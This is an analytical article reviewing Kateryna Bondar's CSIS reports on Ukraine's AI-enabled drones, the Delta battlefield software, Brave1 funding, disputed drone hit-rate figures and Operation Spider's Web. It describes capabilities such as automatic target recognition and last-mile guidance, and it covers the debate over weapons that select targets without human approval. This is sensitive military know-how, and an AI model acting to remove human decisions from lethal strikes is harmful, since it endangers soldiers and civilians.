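# Kateryna Bondar on Ukraine's AI-enabled autonomous warfare

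## Her background and first reports on Ukraine's military AI, to 2024

Kateryna Bondar is a Ukrainian policy analyst who studies military artificial intelligence (AI) at the Wadhwani AI Center of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Since 2024 she has written a series of reports on how Ukraine develops AI for its war with Russia, mainly for drones and the software commanders use to follow the fighting. Russia first seized Ukrainian territory in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Bondar examines how much Ukrainian weapons do without a person directing them, and what the United States should learn from them. She described battlefield AI as experimental in 2024, but her views changed as the technology did, and by 2026 she was calling for a new definition of autonomous weapons.

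### Career and access

Bondar came to military technology from public administration. She studied international relations in Kyiv and worked at Microsoft as a financial control manager. After Ukraine's revolution of 2014 she joined the National Reforms Council, a body under the president, and the team that coordinated reform at the Ministry of Finance. She managed technical assistance projects in the Ministry of Defence for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, from 2017 to 2019 according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Kateryna Bondar*. She later advised the government on reform in defence, finance and innovation, according to CSIS. After the 2022 invasion she helped Western military intelligence agencies exchange information and handled part of the G7 countries' financial support for Ukraine. CSIS then took her on as a fellow, and by June 2026 she was a senior fellow.

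Bondar's reports draw on conversations with ministry officials, brigade commanders, manufacturers and the engineers who write the army's software. Few outside analysts have comparable sources. Most of her sources are unnamed, and Ukraine classifies much of their work, so readers can rarely check what they told her.

A reader might also suspect Bondar of partiality, because she worked for the government whose programmes she assesses, many of her interviewees have a product to sell or a ministry to defend, and she recommends that Washington give Ukraine computing power, training and strategic advice. But she writes bluntly about Ukrainian institutions, including their corruption, duplicated effort and inexperienced political leaders. Her performance figures are a greater risk, because she often takes them from ministries and developers without a second source.

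### What counts as autonomous

An unmanned system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, though a person may still steer it constantly. An FPV (first-person view) drone, for example, is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Bondar gives the US military's definition of autonomy as a system's ability to reach a goal with little or no supervision in complex, unpredictable conditions. Ukrainian law defines neither autonomy nor autonomous weapons. Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned, or for a drone with basic navigation software, so their announcements can make the machines sound more capable than they are.

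The US Department of Defense applies a narrower test to weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon still meets this definition if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Last-mile navigation, software that steers a drone through its final approach after an operator has confirmed the target, therefore leaves the weapon semi-autonomous. So does automatic target recognition, which detects, classifies and tracks objects in sensor data, as long as a person chooses the target from the objects it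 finds.

Many writers draw the same distinction by saying that a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each engagement and "on the loop" when a person supervises and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates the first with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with autonomous weapons that an operator supervises. US rules ban neither. The US directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and a similar panel to approve them again before fielding. It exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack.

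Bondar treats autonomous weapons as a subset of autonomous systems, but a weapon can count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive without meeting the broad definition of autonomy. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters without an operator from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the directive. Yet the Harpy does not pursue goals in complex and unpredictable surroundings, as the broad definition requires. So when Bondar wrote in March 2025 that autonomy was absent from the battlefield in Ukraine, she did not settle whether autonomous weapons were there.

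### Volunteers first, ministries second

Her series opened in November 2024 with CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*. Before 2022, she writes, the Ukrainian government did not prioritise AI in defence, despite years of war in the eastern region of Donbas. She traces the later growth of military AI to software that contained no AI. Between 2014 and 2022, volunteers from the technology industry built 11 systems for mapping the battlefield and managing operations, usually at the direct request of front-line units. One of them, the artillery program Kropyva, reached 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian artillery units. The army's official project, Dzvin, ran into bureaucracy and corruption, and military officials told CSIS that it had become irrelevant. Soldiers began using the volunteers' programs to record what they saw in digital form, and those records were later used to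 train AI models.

After the invasion, military AI went from a side project to a main occupation for many engineers. Bondar writes that about two dozen private companies were developing it at the start of 2022, and over a thousand in 2024. But she also cites a 2024 study for the Ministry of Digital Transformation that found only 243 AI-focused companies in Ukraine. Both numbers can be correct only if the thousand includes drone makers and other firms that add some AI to a product, and Bondar does not explain how she counted.

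State bodies followed:

- The Ministry of Defence's Center for Innovation and Defense Technologies took over the volunteers' mapping software, Delta, in 2023 and began adding AI to it in 2024.
- The armed forces created a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, to introduce unmanned systems, train units and write doctrine.
- Defence Intelligence and the Security Service adopted AI for analysing battlefield data and took a leading role in long-range strikes on Russia.
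- The Ministry of Digital Transformation, a civilian ministry, launched the Army of Drones programme to buy drones and train pilots, and announced that it would propose no regulation of AI in defence.

No common strategy guided them, and Bondar counts this among the system's main weaknesses.

The government chose to adopt commercial AI because officials concluded that private firms developed it faster and better than the state could. The state's job was then to approve, test and pay for it. The Ministry of Defence set out to cut the time for introducing new equipment from over two years to about 45 days, and the government raised the permitted profit margin for drone makers from 1 to 25 per cent. Payment was the hardest part. Bondar estimates the defence industry's capacity in 2024 at about USD 20 billion, against a procurement budget of at most USD 6 billion. Industry sources told her that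 factories could make more than 2 million FPV drones that year, of which the government had ordered 1 million.

Bondar found in 2024 that AI in Ukraine's military mostly informed and assisted people. Firms and units were testing many tools at the front and in strikes inside Russia, but nobody had yet fielded AI in a fully autonomous mode. Commanders and manufacturers expected semi-autonomous systems, in which a person only confirms the strike, within a year or two. Manufacturers have an incentive to exaggerate, so their restraint makes the finding more credible. The finding is weakest for long-range drones, because officials told CSIS that AI played an important role in them but did not disclose everything it did.

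### Brave1

In practice, start-ups encounter this policy through Brave1, the government's platform for funding, testing and connecting defence-technology companies. Bondar dates it to July 2023, but the Ministry of Digital Transformation and its partners founded it on 26 April that year, according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a Marketplace of the Latest Technologies for the Ukrainian Military*.

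A developer can join Brave1 with only an idea, the Odessa Journal reported. Military experts then review the proposal against needs identified by the armed forces. A developer who passes can apply for expert advice, testing and money. In an earlier round, the review score determined the size of the grant, from UAH 500,000 for 4 points to UAH 8 million (about USD 194,000 at 2024 exchange rates) for 7, according to Militarnyi's *From UAH 500 thousand to 8 million*. The current programme keeps that range but bases the amount on the technology's maturity, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. Applicants for EU-funded grants must also pitch their project, and a committee that includes the Ministry of Defence and the General Staff picks the winners, under the rules in EEAS's *EU4UA Defence Tech*. Once a product works, Brave1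 helps the firm register it under NATO's cataloguing standards and win a contract. Military units can then order it on Brave1 Market, an online shop.

Brave1 has grown much larger since Bondar described it. She counted 299 grants worth USD 6.5 million by September 2024. In December 2025 state auditors found over 2,350 developers and nearly 4,900 registered products, according to ArmyInform's *Brave1 grants accelerate technology development for the Security and Defense Sector* (2025). By September 2026 Brave1 had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth UAH 6.2 billion, according to *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* (2026) in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

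Bondar had described Brave1 as a source of small grants for early-stage firms, but most of its grant money now goes to much larger projects. The 977 ordinary grants totalled UAH 2.3 billion, an average of about UAH 2.4 million each, with the largest share going to drones and ground robots. Another UAH 3.7 billion, about 60 per cent of the total, went to 34 projects in competitions for products with set specifications, including cruise and ballistic missiles, air defence, explosives and autonomy. In October 2026 Ukraine announced further competitions for air-to-air missiles and radars, according to Militarnyi's *Development of Air-to-Air Missiles and Radars* (2026).

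Units bought drones worth more than UAH 35 billion on Brave1 Market in a year, according to an interview published by РБК-Україна, *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* (July 2026). In it, Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said grants were barely noticeable beside spending on finished products. He defended them by arguing that a small improvement in cost or effect is repeated in every later purchase.

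### Delta and the American plan

After writing about the makers of military software, Bondar examined one product in *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, published by CSIS in December 2024. CJADC2 stands for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the US plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. For example, if a navy aircraft spots a missile launcher that only an army battery can reach, a shared network should carry the sighting to the battery without staff officers copying it from one system to another. The Pentagon has struggled to achieve this for decades.

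Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, merges many data sources into one shared map. It began in 2016, when engineers in the volunteer group Aerorozvidka made a digital map of enemy positions for soldiers in Donbas. Developers added applications as users ran into new problems. Drone crews were jamming one another and competing for frequencies, so the team built Mission Control, a flight schedule in which crews now plan around 106,000 missions a month. The team later added live video, drone identification and encrypted messaging. The lead developer counted more than 30 releases in 2022. Bondar compares this path to that of Amazon, which sold only books before it expanded to other goods. The Ministry of Defence took Delta over in 2023, and by August 2024 the whole defence sector had officially adopted it. Delta is a partial exception to her finding that the state adopts private technology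 and does not build its own, because government engineers now develop what volunteers started.

Delta takes in reports and images from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors, scouts, allies and civilians in occupied territory. It gives users a layered map, video, alerts and messages. Their access depends on their place in the chain of command. For example, a reconnaissance crew might book a flight in Mission Control and stream its video to approved viewers. A viewer, or software that searches drone footage for enemy equipment, detects a vehicle. The vehicle becomes an object on the map, with a type, a picture and a note of who reported it. A commander who has set an alert for that area receives a message, looks at the image, and can contact the person who reported it if anything seems doubtful. The commander then decides whether to strike and with what. If the commander chooses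 artillery, the gunners may well work in Kropyva, which exchanges data with Delta but is not fully integrated with it. In late 2024 the developers were still writing software to follow a target through the whole kill chain, from finding it to striking it and assessing the result.

Set against the main functions of CJADC2, Delta's record at the end of 2024 was uneven.

| Function | What Delta did | What it lacked |
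|---|---|---|
| One picture from many sensors | Combined military, civilian and allied reports on a single map | Easy access where internet connections fail, since the data sits on servers abroad |
| Use across services and ranks | Served all branches, from front-line tablets to senior command | Wide individual use: 100,000 users was still a goal |
| Links with allies | Showed compatibility with 15 systems from 10 countries in 2023; connected to Poland's TOPAZ artillery system in 2024 | A long record outside tests and exercises |
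| Help with decisions | Sent alerts and flagged objects in video | The planned AI platform for analysis |
| Assigning and tracking strikes | Scheduled drone missions and shared data with Kropyva | Finished software for the full engagement cycle |

Delta collected and shared information well but did much less to direct weapons. In most of the paper Bondar claims only that it "closely resembles" the CJADC2 concept, and the evidence supports that. In her conclusions she goes further, calling Delta an integrated command-and-control system and writing that Ukraine has succeeded in building software from US and NATO weapons directly into it. Much of her evidence for the allied links comes from demonstrations and exercises. She also writes that Delta supports nearly the entire Ukrainian military, which is hard to reconcile with a target of 100,000 users in a force several times that size, unless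 one account often serves a whole unit.

The comparison with the United States is only partly fair. Delta's developers started with an empty map and had to serve one country fighting one enemy, on a front of a little over 1,000 kilometres. The US plan has to incorporate aircraft, ships and satellites from several decades, serve forces around the world, and satisfy allies with different secrecy rules. Ukraine also accepted risks that a peacetime military would find hard to approve. Its soldiers run military applications on personal phones, and in 2024 using the secure environment for those phones was still voluntary. But Ukraine also had legacy problems, including Soviet command habits and a mixture of donated equipment.

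Dzvin is a better test of Bondar's argument than the Pentagon is. The volunteers' system displaced Dzvin, an official project that was supposed to provide similar capabilities in the same country during the same war. That supports her view that developers should start with one useful tool and expand it at users' request. But it is a single case, and corruption may explain Dzvin's failure just as well as its top-down design does.

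Bondar herself complicated the bottom-up story in a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank. *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (Bondar, 2025) covers command, communications, computing and intelligence together. In it, she credits much of Ukraine's success in working with allies to planning from above. From 2014 onwards, Ukraine deliberately chose radios, encryption and data formats that NATO forces could use. Volunteers could build quickly partly because the state had settled on common standards. Setting such standards is probably the lesson that transfers best to the United States, since they can help old equipment as well as new.

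The Hague paper overstates how early the links worked. In it, Bondar writes that by late 2021 allied surveillance feeds could enter Ukrainian command networks with little difficulty. But in her paper on Delta, she dates the system's confirmed use of Link 16, NATO's tactical data link, to 2023, and notes that the Ukrainian team tested only one standard in a 2019 NATO exercise.

Microsoft, Bondar's former employer, helped pay for the Hague research, as the paper discloses. In it, she praises Microsoft for moving Ukrainian government data abroad and recommends that NATO form closer partnerships with technology firms. Microsoft's money need not have shaped that recommendation, which is consistent with her 2024 reports, paid for by CSIS's general funds. She also urges NATO to prefer small AI models, each trained for one task, and to teach soldiers where those models fail, which serves large software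 companies less well.

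## The March 2025 report: what AI did in Ukrainian drones

After her papers on software makers and on Delta, Bondar turned to weapons in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which CSIS published in March 2025. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and built the report around 11 case studies, most of them of commercial products. In an interview with Scott Nover for the news outlet GZERO, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she said her military contacts had told her that press articles made Ukraine sound far more advanced than it was. She wanted to assess objectively what was in use.

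### Robots in place of soldiers

Officials and manufacturers repeatedly told Bondar that the aim was to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines. No written strategy sets this out, but she found that it already guided what commanders bought. Russia has far more people to send to the front, and soldiers tire, panic and miss things in the mass of data that sensors now produce. As a first step, the Ukrainian military was connecting drones and artillery in a single kill chain. The second step was to run whole operations with unmanned machines.

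Ukrainian forces tried the second step in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, where dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions without any infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while the drones supported them from the air, and the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. The assault destroyed the positions and showed that Ukraine could keep its soldiers out of an attack. But people steered the machines remotely throughout, so it did not show that machines could conduct an attack on their own. In April 2026, Ukrainian units reportedly captured a Russian position using only aerial and ground robots, according to Kasapoğlu's Hudson Institute report, *Ukraine's Drone War*. That operation also doesn't establish how much the machines did without human control.

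Bondar's main finding was that autonomy in the US military's broad sense was not yet on the battlefield, chiefly because AI had not developed far enough. Ukraine had AI only for separate tasks, and Bondar examined three: intelligence analysis, automatic target recognition and navigation. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, described a similar stage that June, with both armies adding limited machine learning to new drones on the way to fully AI-powered ones.

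### Intelligence analysis

In intelligence work, AI searches data from cameras, microphones and messages, and people decide what to do about it. The volunteers who became the Avengers team, part of the Delta project, started in 2022 with fixed cameras along main roads. They labelled the footage and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine. The team then turned to drone footage, in which the angle, resolution and size of objects vary much more.

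The team wrote common labelling rules so that volunteers and companies would tag images the same way, and combined the results in a "universal military data set". It also set aside separate test images, such as a tank in camouflage or behind a net, to measure how well a model performs on examples it was not trained on. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Outside developers can train their own models on selected data inside the ministry's secure system. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the data stays there and only the finished software leaves (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*).

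Computing power was scarce, so the software ranked live video streams by how much was happening in them, and the team kept its most intensive analysis for blurred or high-altitude footage. Human operators still did most of the classifying and logging.

Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for low-flying aircraft, is her best-documented case. Its models separate possible threats from traffic, birds and voices, then classify each threat by its sound. The network can work out an aircraft's position, course and speed by comparing the direction of the sound at several stations. Each station costs about USD 500 and detects drones up to 4.8 km away and cruise missiles up to 6.9 km away. Detections usually appear in Delta within 12 seconds. The developers need about a week of recordings to add a new type of threat. Ukraine can leave many radars off until Zvook raises an alert.

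At the time, Zvook covered about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly a thirtieth of the country. Bondar gives its false-positive rate, 1.6 per cent, but not the share of aircraft it misses, which matters more for an air-defence alarm.

Bondar is less careful with a claim about Griselda, a system that transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and extracts names and places from them. Its founder estimated that it cut human labour by 99 per cent. She attributes that number to him in the case study, but her key findings present it as a fact about AI in intelligence.

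### Automatic target recognition

Automatic target recognition runs similar image analysis on board the drone. Bondar reports that the distance at which it works had grown from 300 metres to about 1 km on average in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions.

Such software can identify an object's type, but the type does not always show whether the object is a military target. One Ukrainian product, ZIR, recognises infantry, artillery and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans. Determining whether a minivan is a military target requires knowing who is inside and what they are doing, and in Ukrainian practice a person supplied that knowledge.

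Bondar's account of this function mixes current and future capabilities. She writes that AI excels at ranking targets by threat, but a few paragraphs later she says that systems in the field were limited to basic recognition and tracking. She says AI can recognize decoys and camouflaged targets, but also lists decoys and camouflage as sources of error. Retraining on recent footage helps, and she says developers do it often, but she gives no error rates. A National Guard drone commander told the technology writer David Hambling that software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, and that this was especially difficult in summer, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of Hambling's article.

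### Last-mile navigation

Ordinary FPV pilots must steer by hand until impact, and they often lose their drones in the last few hundred metres. Jammers protect many targets, hills and buildings block the radio signal near the ground, and video delay makes moving vehicles hard to hit. Last-mile navigation takes over the steering for this final stretch.

In the systems Bondar describes, the pilot flies to the area, searches for a target through the camera, confirms it and switches on the lock. Software then tracks the target in the image and steers towards it. If the radio link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the software took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The drone usually hits somewhere on a tank or trench rather than a chosen weak point.

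The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones sent against a warehouse near the border. For the third attempt, a different crew used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The navigator checked the building against a map, and the pilot locked on. The drone lost contact with them as it descended but still hit the wall.

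No one was steering the drone at the end, but it was not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, because people had chosen the building. A drone would meet the definition if it searched an area, picked one vehicle from several and attacked it without human approval. Some Ukrainian firms were working towards this. The Fourth Law, which makes a last-mile module, told Bondar that it planned to add automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing, so that eventually a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map.

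Bondar writes that operators can override the autonomous functions. But last-mile navigation is most useful when the link has failed, and the operator can't override it then. If a civilian approaches the target after the pilot has lost contact, the attack goes ahead. The distance drones can fly after locking onto a target is growing. The New York Times reported that one manufacturer extended its lock range over successive versions from 400 metres to 2,000 by summer 2025.

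### Testing the success rate

Bondar claims that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. She adds that a crew can often achieve its objective with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

If every drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit. That gives 5 to 10 drones before and about 1.3 to 1.4 after, so "one or two" fits. "Eight or nine" implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, near the bottom of her range. Her summary that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" understates the improvement except near the top of that range, since the improvement is 3.5 to 4 times from 20 per cent but 7 to 8 times from 10 per cent.

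Attempts against the same target are rarely independent, because a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next. Suppose half of all targets have jammers, and a drone has a 5 per cent chance of hitting those and a 35 per cent chance of hitting the rest. The average chance of a first drone hitting is 20 per cent, so the simple formula gives 5 drones per target. But crews who kept trying until they hit every target would need an average of about 11 per target. Last-mile navigation could therefore save more drones against well-defended targets than the formula implies.

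The percentages are weakly sourced. Bondar writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the product, and she doesn't say which launches the figures include. A Ukrainian official had already predicted a rate of about 80 per cent for AI-operated FPV drones in Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, from November 2024. The same official put the rate for most ordinary FPV units at 30 to 50 per cent, and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. Bondar's interviewees estimated 10 to 15 per cent for most missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots, but she left the higher range out of her headline comparison.

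One FPV drone team's success rate depended heavily on which missions were counted. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jakub Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer on an FPV team in Donbas, flying drones without navigation aids. His team hit its target and set off the explosive in 43 per cent of sorties. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference.

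Jajcay's figures also allow a rough check on the claim for AI. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his team's sorties. If last-mile navigation had saved all of them, the success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent, which is within Bondar's range. That assumption is generous, since some drones must have lost contact before the pilot had found a target, though the software might also have prevented some pilot errors. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore believable as a good result, but the team's success rate would have less than doubled.

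| Success rate without guidance | Drones per hit without guidance | Improvement if guidance achieves 70–80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 to 8 times |
| 20% | 5 | 3.5 to 4 times |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| 43% (Jajcay) | 2.3 | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 to 1.6 times |

National totals offer some support for Bondar's low baseline of 10 to 20 per cent. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, FPV drones attacked 30,000 to 45,000 targets a month in 2025, or 360,000 to 540,000 over the year. Ukraine built close to three million FPV drones that year, according to the Institute for the Study of War. That comes to one target for every six to eight drones, or 12 to 18 per cent. But this counts every drone built, including those in storage and those that never took off. Jajcay found that a quarter of his drones had a fault that prevented take-off, which better guidance cannot fix.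 If Bondar's baseline counts all drones supplied and her 70 to 80 per cent counts only drones that locked on to a target, she is comparing two different things. DroneXL (2026) reported a larger total of 819,737 video-confirmed strikes by all types of drone in 2025, but it counts hits and not launches, so it cannot show what share of launched drones succeeded.

Other field reports from 2025 and 2026 conflict. The Bumblebee's maker claimed over 70 per cent direct hits in a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026). Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reported that a Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones gave a figure above 80 per cent for the Hornet, a longer-range model from the same venture. An enemy has less reason than a seller to exaggerate a weapon's accuracy, but it also sees fewer of the failures. A Ukrainian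 pilot told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters in November 2025 that his crew could not have hit an apparent tank 20 km away without AI guidance. But the National Guard commander whom Hambling interviewed called his own tests "quite inconclusive" and said that a skilled, well-equipped pilot could reach 80 per cent unaided. Technicians who work with AI-assisted drones told The New York Times that these tended to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

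These accounts are easier to reconcile if guidance mainly helps weak pilots and drones under jamming. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, cited an estimate that AI targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, which is similar to Bondar's multiplier. Bondar also reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. For an army short of trained people, making novices effective quickly may be worth more than raising the hit rate of its best crews. However, none of these sources compares guided and unguided drones flown by the same crews against similar targets, which would be necessary to confirm how much the software adds.

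The savings from guidance depend on the same uncertain baseline. Jajcay put the materials for one sortie at about USD 500, and The Fourth Law told Bondar that its module cost USD 50 to 100. At her baseline, a hit costs USD 2,500 to 5,000 without guidance and about USD 750 to 860 with a USD 100 module. Guidance would have saved Jajcay's team much less, cutting the cost per hit from about USD 1,160 to USD 810 at best.

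### How many drones had it

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million built that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher, and she was probably right. One software firm, NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters it had delivered more than 10,000 targeting units to drone makers by November 2024.

She also estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, though Ukraine had published no such target. Breaking Defense calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That is far too high, because if half of a fleet of constant size becomes three to four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, total hits rise by a factor of only 2 to 2.5. Even an eightfold improvement in the guided half would raise total hits by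 a factor of only 4.5.

Ukraine seems to have missed that mark in 2025, though the evidence is patchy. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of the year, but The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still "far more abundant" and caused most wounds. But in October, DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) had described last-mile targeting as fairly standard across the FPV fleet. NORDA's total is less than 2 per cent of that year's FPV production, so for DroneXL's description to hold, dozens of other suppliers would have had to deliver far more modules.

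By 2026 the technology was no longer marginal. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. A defence source said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Ukraine thus used as many Hornets in one quarter as it had planned to buy AI-equipped drones of all types in 2024.

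### Why people still decided

In the report, Bondar gives immature technology as the main reason for the lack of autonomy. But she told Nover that Ukrainian developers could already put target recognition and autonomous flight on the same drone, and "basically, this drone can be autonomous". The military did not let it operate autonomously, because the software still made too many mistakes. In one case it had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those involved concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Every branch she spoke to, from front-line units to those that strike deep inside Russia, said it did not yet trust the technology.

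The military did not let drones act on their own choice of target, for safety reasons. Bondar said that Ukraine "doesn't put ethical questions as the first priority" and that it had no regulation limiting military AI. The Ministry of Digital Transformation promised in a white paper to respect international law and not to restrict developers, but the paper had no legal force. Bondar joked that Ukraine wanted to comply with international laws "which don't exist". There is no binding treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, but the ordinary laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, apply to every weapon.

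Bondar calls the Ukrainian approach "human in the loop", but she sometimes means only that a person can stop a system that is already acting, which is "human on the loop". Without legal definitions, Ukrainian commanders had no fixed boundary between the two. They relied on a shared understanding of the limit, which they could change without changing any rule.

In her conclusions, Bondar calls full autonomy "high risk" unless operators can understand how the AI reaches its decisions. Small models are quicker to train, she writes, but they are black boxes, and their behaviour in combat is unpredictable. She also wants armies to include autonomous systems in their doctrine and training before relying on them. She expected people to keep making the decision to attack for the time being, and perhaps to move later to a more distant, supervisory role.

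Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots Campaign, told The New York Times that a weapon's capacity to select targets by itself is "a moral line that should not be crossed". This objection does not depend on how accurate the software is, whereas the one Bondar heard from Ukrainian officers would weaken as accuracy improved.

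## Long-range strikes and lessons for the United States, mid-2025 to early 2026

Ukrainian officials would not discuss the technology in their long-range drones, so Bondar's March 2025 account relied mainly on an industry representative and one operator. Her chief example was the Lyutyi, a one-way attack drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. CSIS reported that it could fly parts of a planned route by itself but that its final approach was mainly manual. People also prepared each mission, giving the operator a plan of 15 to 20 pages that described the target and the flight minute by minute.

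In spring 2024, CNN's sources attributed the drone's accuracy at the target to "machine vision", according to Militarnyi's *CNN*. Bondar was more cautious about crediting AI, but her evidence for manual control is thin. She infers it partly from the operator's remark that he often had no optical channel, presumably live video, when attacking a target more than 1,250 km away. A pilot without live video has little to steer by, so the remark is at least as consistent with a drone that finishes the flight on its own.

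### Operation Spider's Web

On 28 May 2025, in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar relayed President Zelensky's claim that Ukrainian drones could fly up to 3,000 km. She said that range covered every strategic site in Russia because beyond it was "only Siberia and forest". Four days later, Ukraine attacked a bomber base in Siberia, more than 4,000 km away, using small FPV drones, which she had told her audience flew 5 to 15 km on average.

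The Security Service of Ukraine had smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near the airfields. The day after the attack, CSIS published Bondar's analysis, *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, in which she reports that 117 drones attacked four bases after more than 18 months of planning. The bases were Belaya in Siberia; Olenya in the Arctic; Ivanovo, which housed radar aircraft; and Dyagilevo, where Russia trains bomber crews and repairs their aircraft.

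Pilots outside Russia flew the drones by live video, while autopilot software kept each one steady when the connection lagged. Bondar thinks AI probably helped with aiming too. The Security Service had studied Soviet-era bombers in a Ukrainian museum and chosen points to hit, and official footage showed drones striking those points. But pilots could have learned them from photographs, and Bondar acknowledges that nobody had publicly confirmed any AI-guided strike. She is less careful in her list of lessons, where she writes that AI-enabled targeting lets cheap drones "strike with surgical precision". She gives most of the credit to "organizational ingenuity, deep reconnaissance, and logistical mastery", and this broader judgement is better supported.

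Her damage figures came from Ukraine. She writes in one place that the raid destroyed more than 40 aircraft and in another that it damaged or destroyed them. The difference matters because Russia can repair some of the damaged aircraft. She also repeats a Ukrainian estimate that the raid hit 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers, but she counts A-50 radar planes, which carry no cruise missiles, among the losses. *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age*, another CSIS analysis, is more careful about the source and attributes the claim of "over 30 percent" to Ukraine's president.

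Open-source estimates put the losses at 22 or more aircraft destroyed or damaged, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. That is about half the Ukrainian total, but it is a minimum, so the higher figure could still be correct. At 22 aircraft, the raid hit one for every five drones launched, compared with one for every three on Ukraine's count. Even 22 would be a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds some of these bombers and had fewer than ten A-50s.

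Bondar concluded that cheap drones could do strategic damage and that distance no longer protected an air base. She thought the planners had attacked long-range aviation as a system, including its training and repairs. She recommended that defenders use reinforced hangars, electronic warfare and closer surveillance around bases. She expected future drones to combine navigation, targeting and attack in one autonomous system.

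Bondar contrasts drones costing USD 600 to 1,000 each with aircraft worth billions. All 117 drones therefore cost at most USD 117,000, but the operation also depended on smuggling, intelligence and a year and a half of preparation, whose cost she does not estimate. She warns that such technology is now accessible to armed groups as well as states, but few armed groups could organise a similar operation.

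### Ukraine's "best hope"

Bondar said in December 2025 that Russia had the advantage at the front, so "Ukraine's best hope is deep strikes and destroying the Russian economy first". She was speaking at a briefing in Congress held by the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors security and human rights in Europe, which published the transcript as *From Production to Procurement* (2026). She added that Ukraine could not carry out any of these long-range strikes if its allies stopped sharing intelligence. By then Ukraine made 96 per cent of its drones itself, but it still needed help to find targets.

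The campaign grew in 2026. By some estimates, Ukraine launched more than 7,000 long-range drones in March alone, though *Ukraine's Deep-Strike Drone Campaign Against Russian Oil Infrastructure* notes that the number is hard to confirm. According to the Institute of Central Europe, a Polish research centre, Ukraine hit another airfield in April, Shagol in the Chelyabinsk region, but most of its deep strikes were against energy sites.

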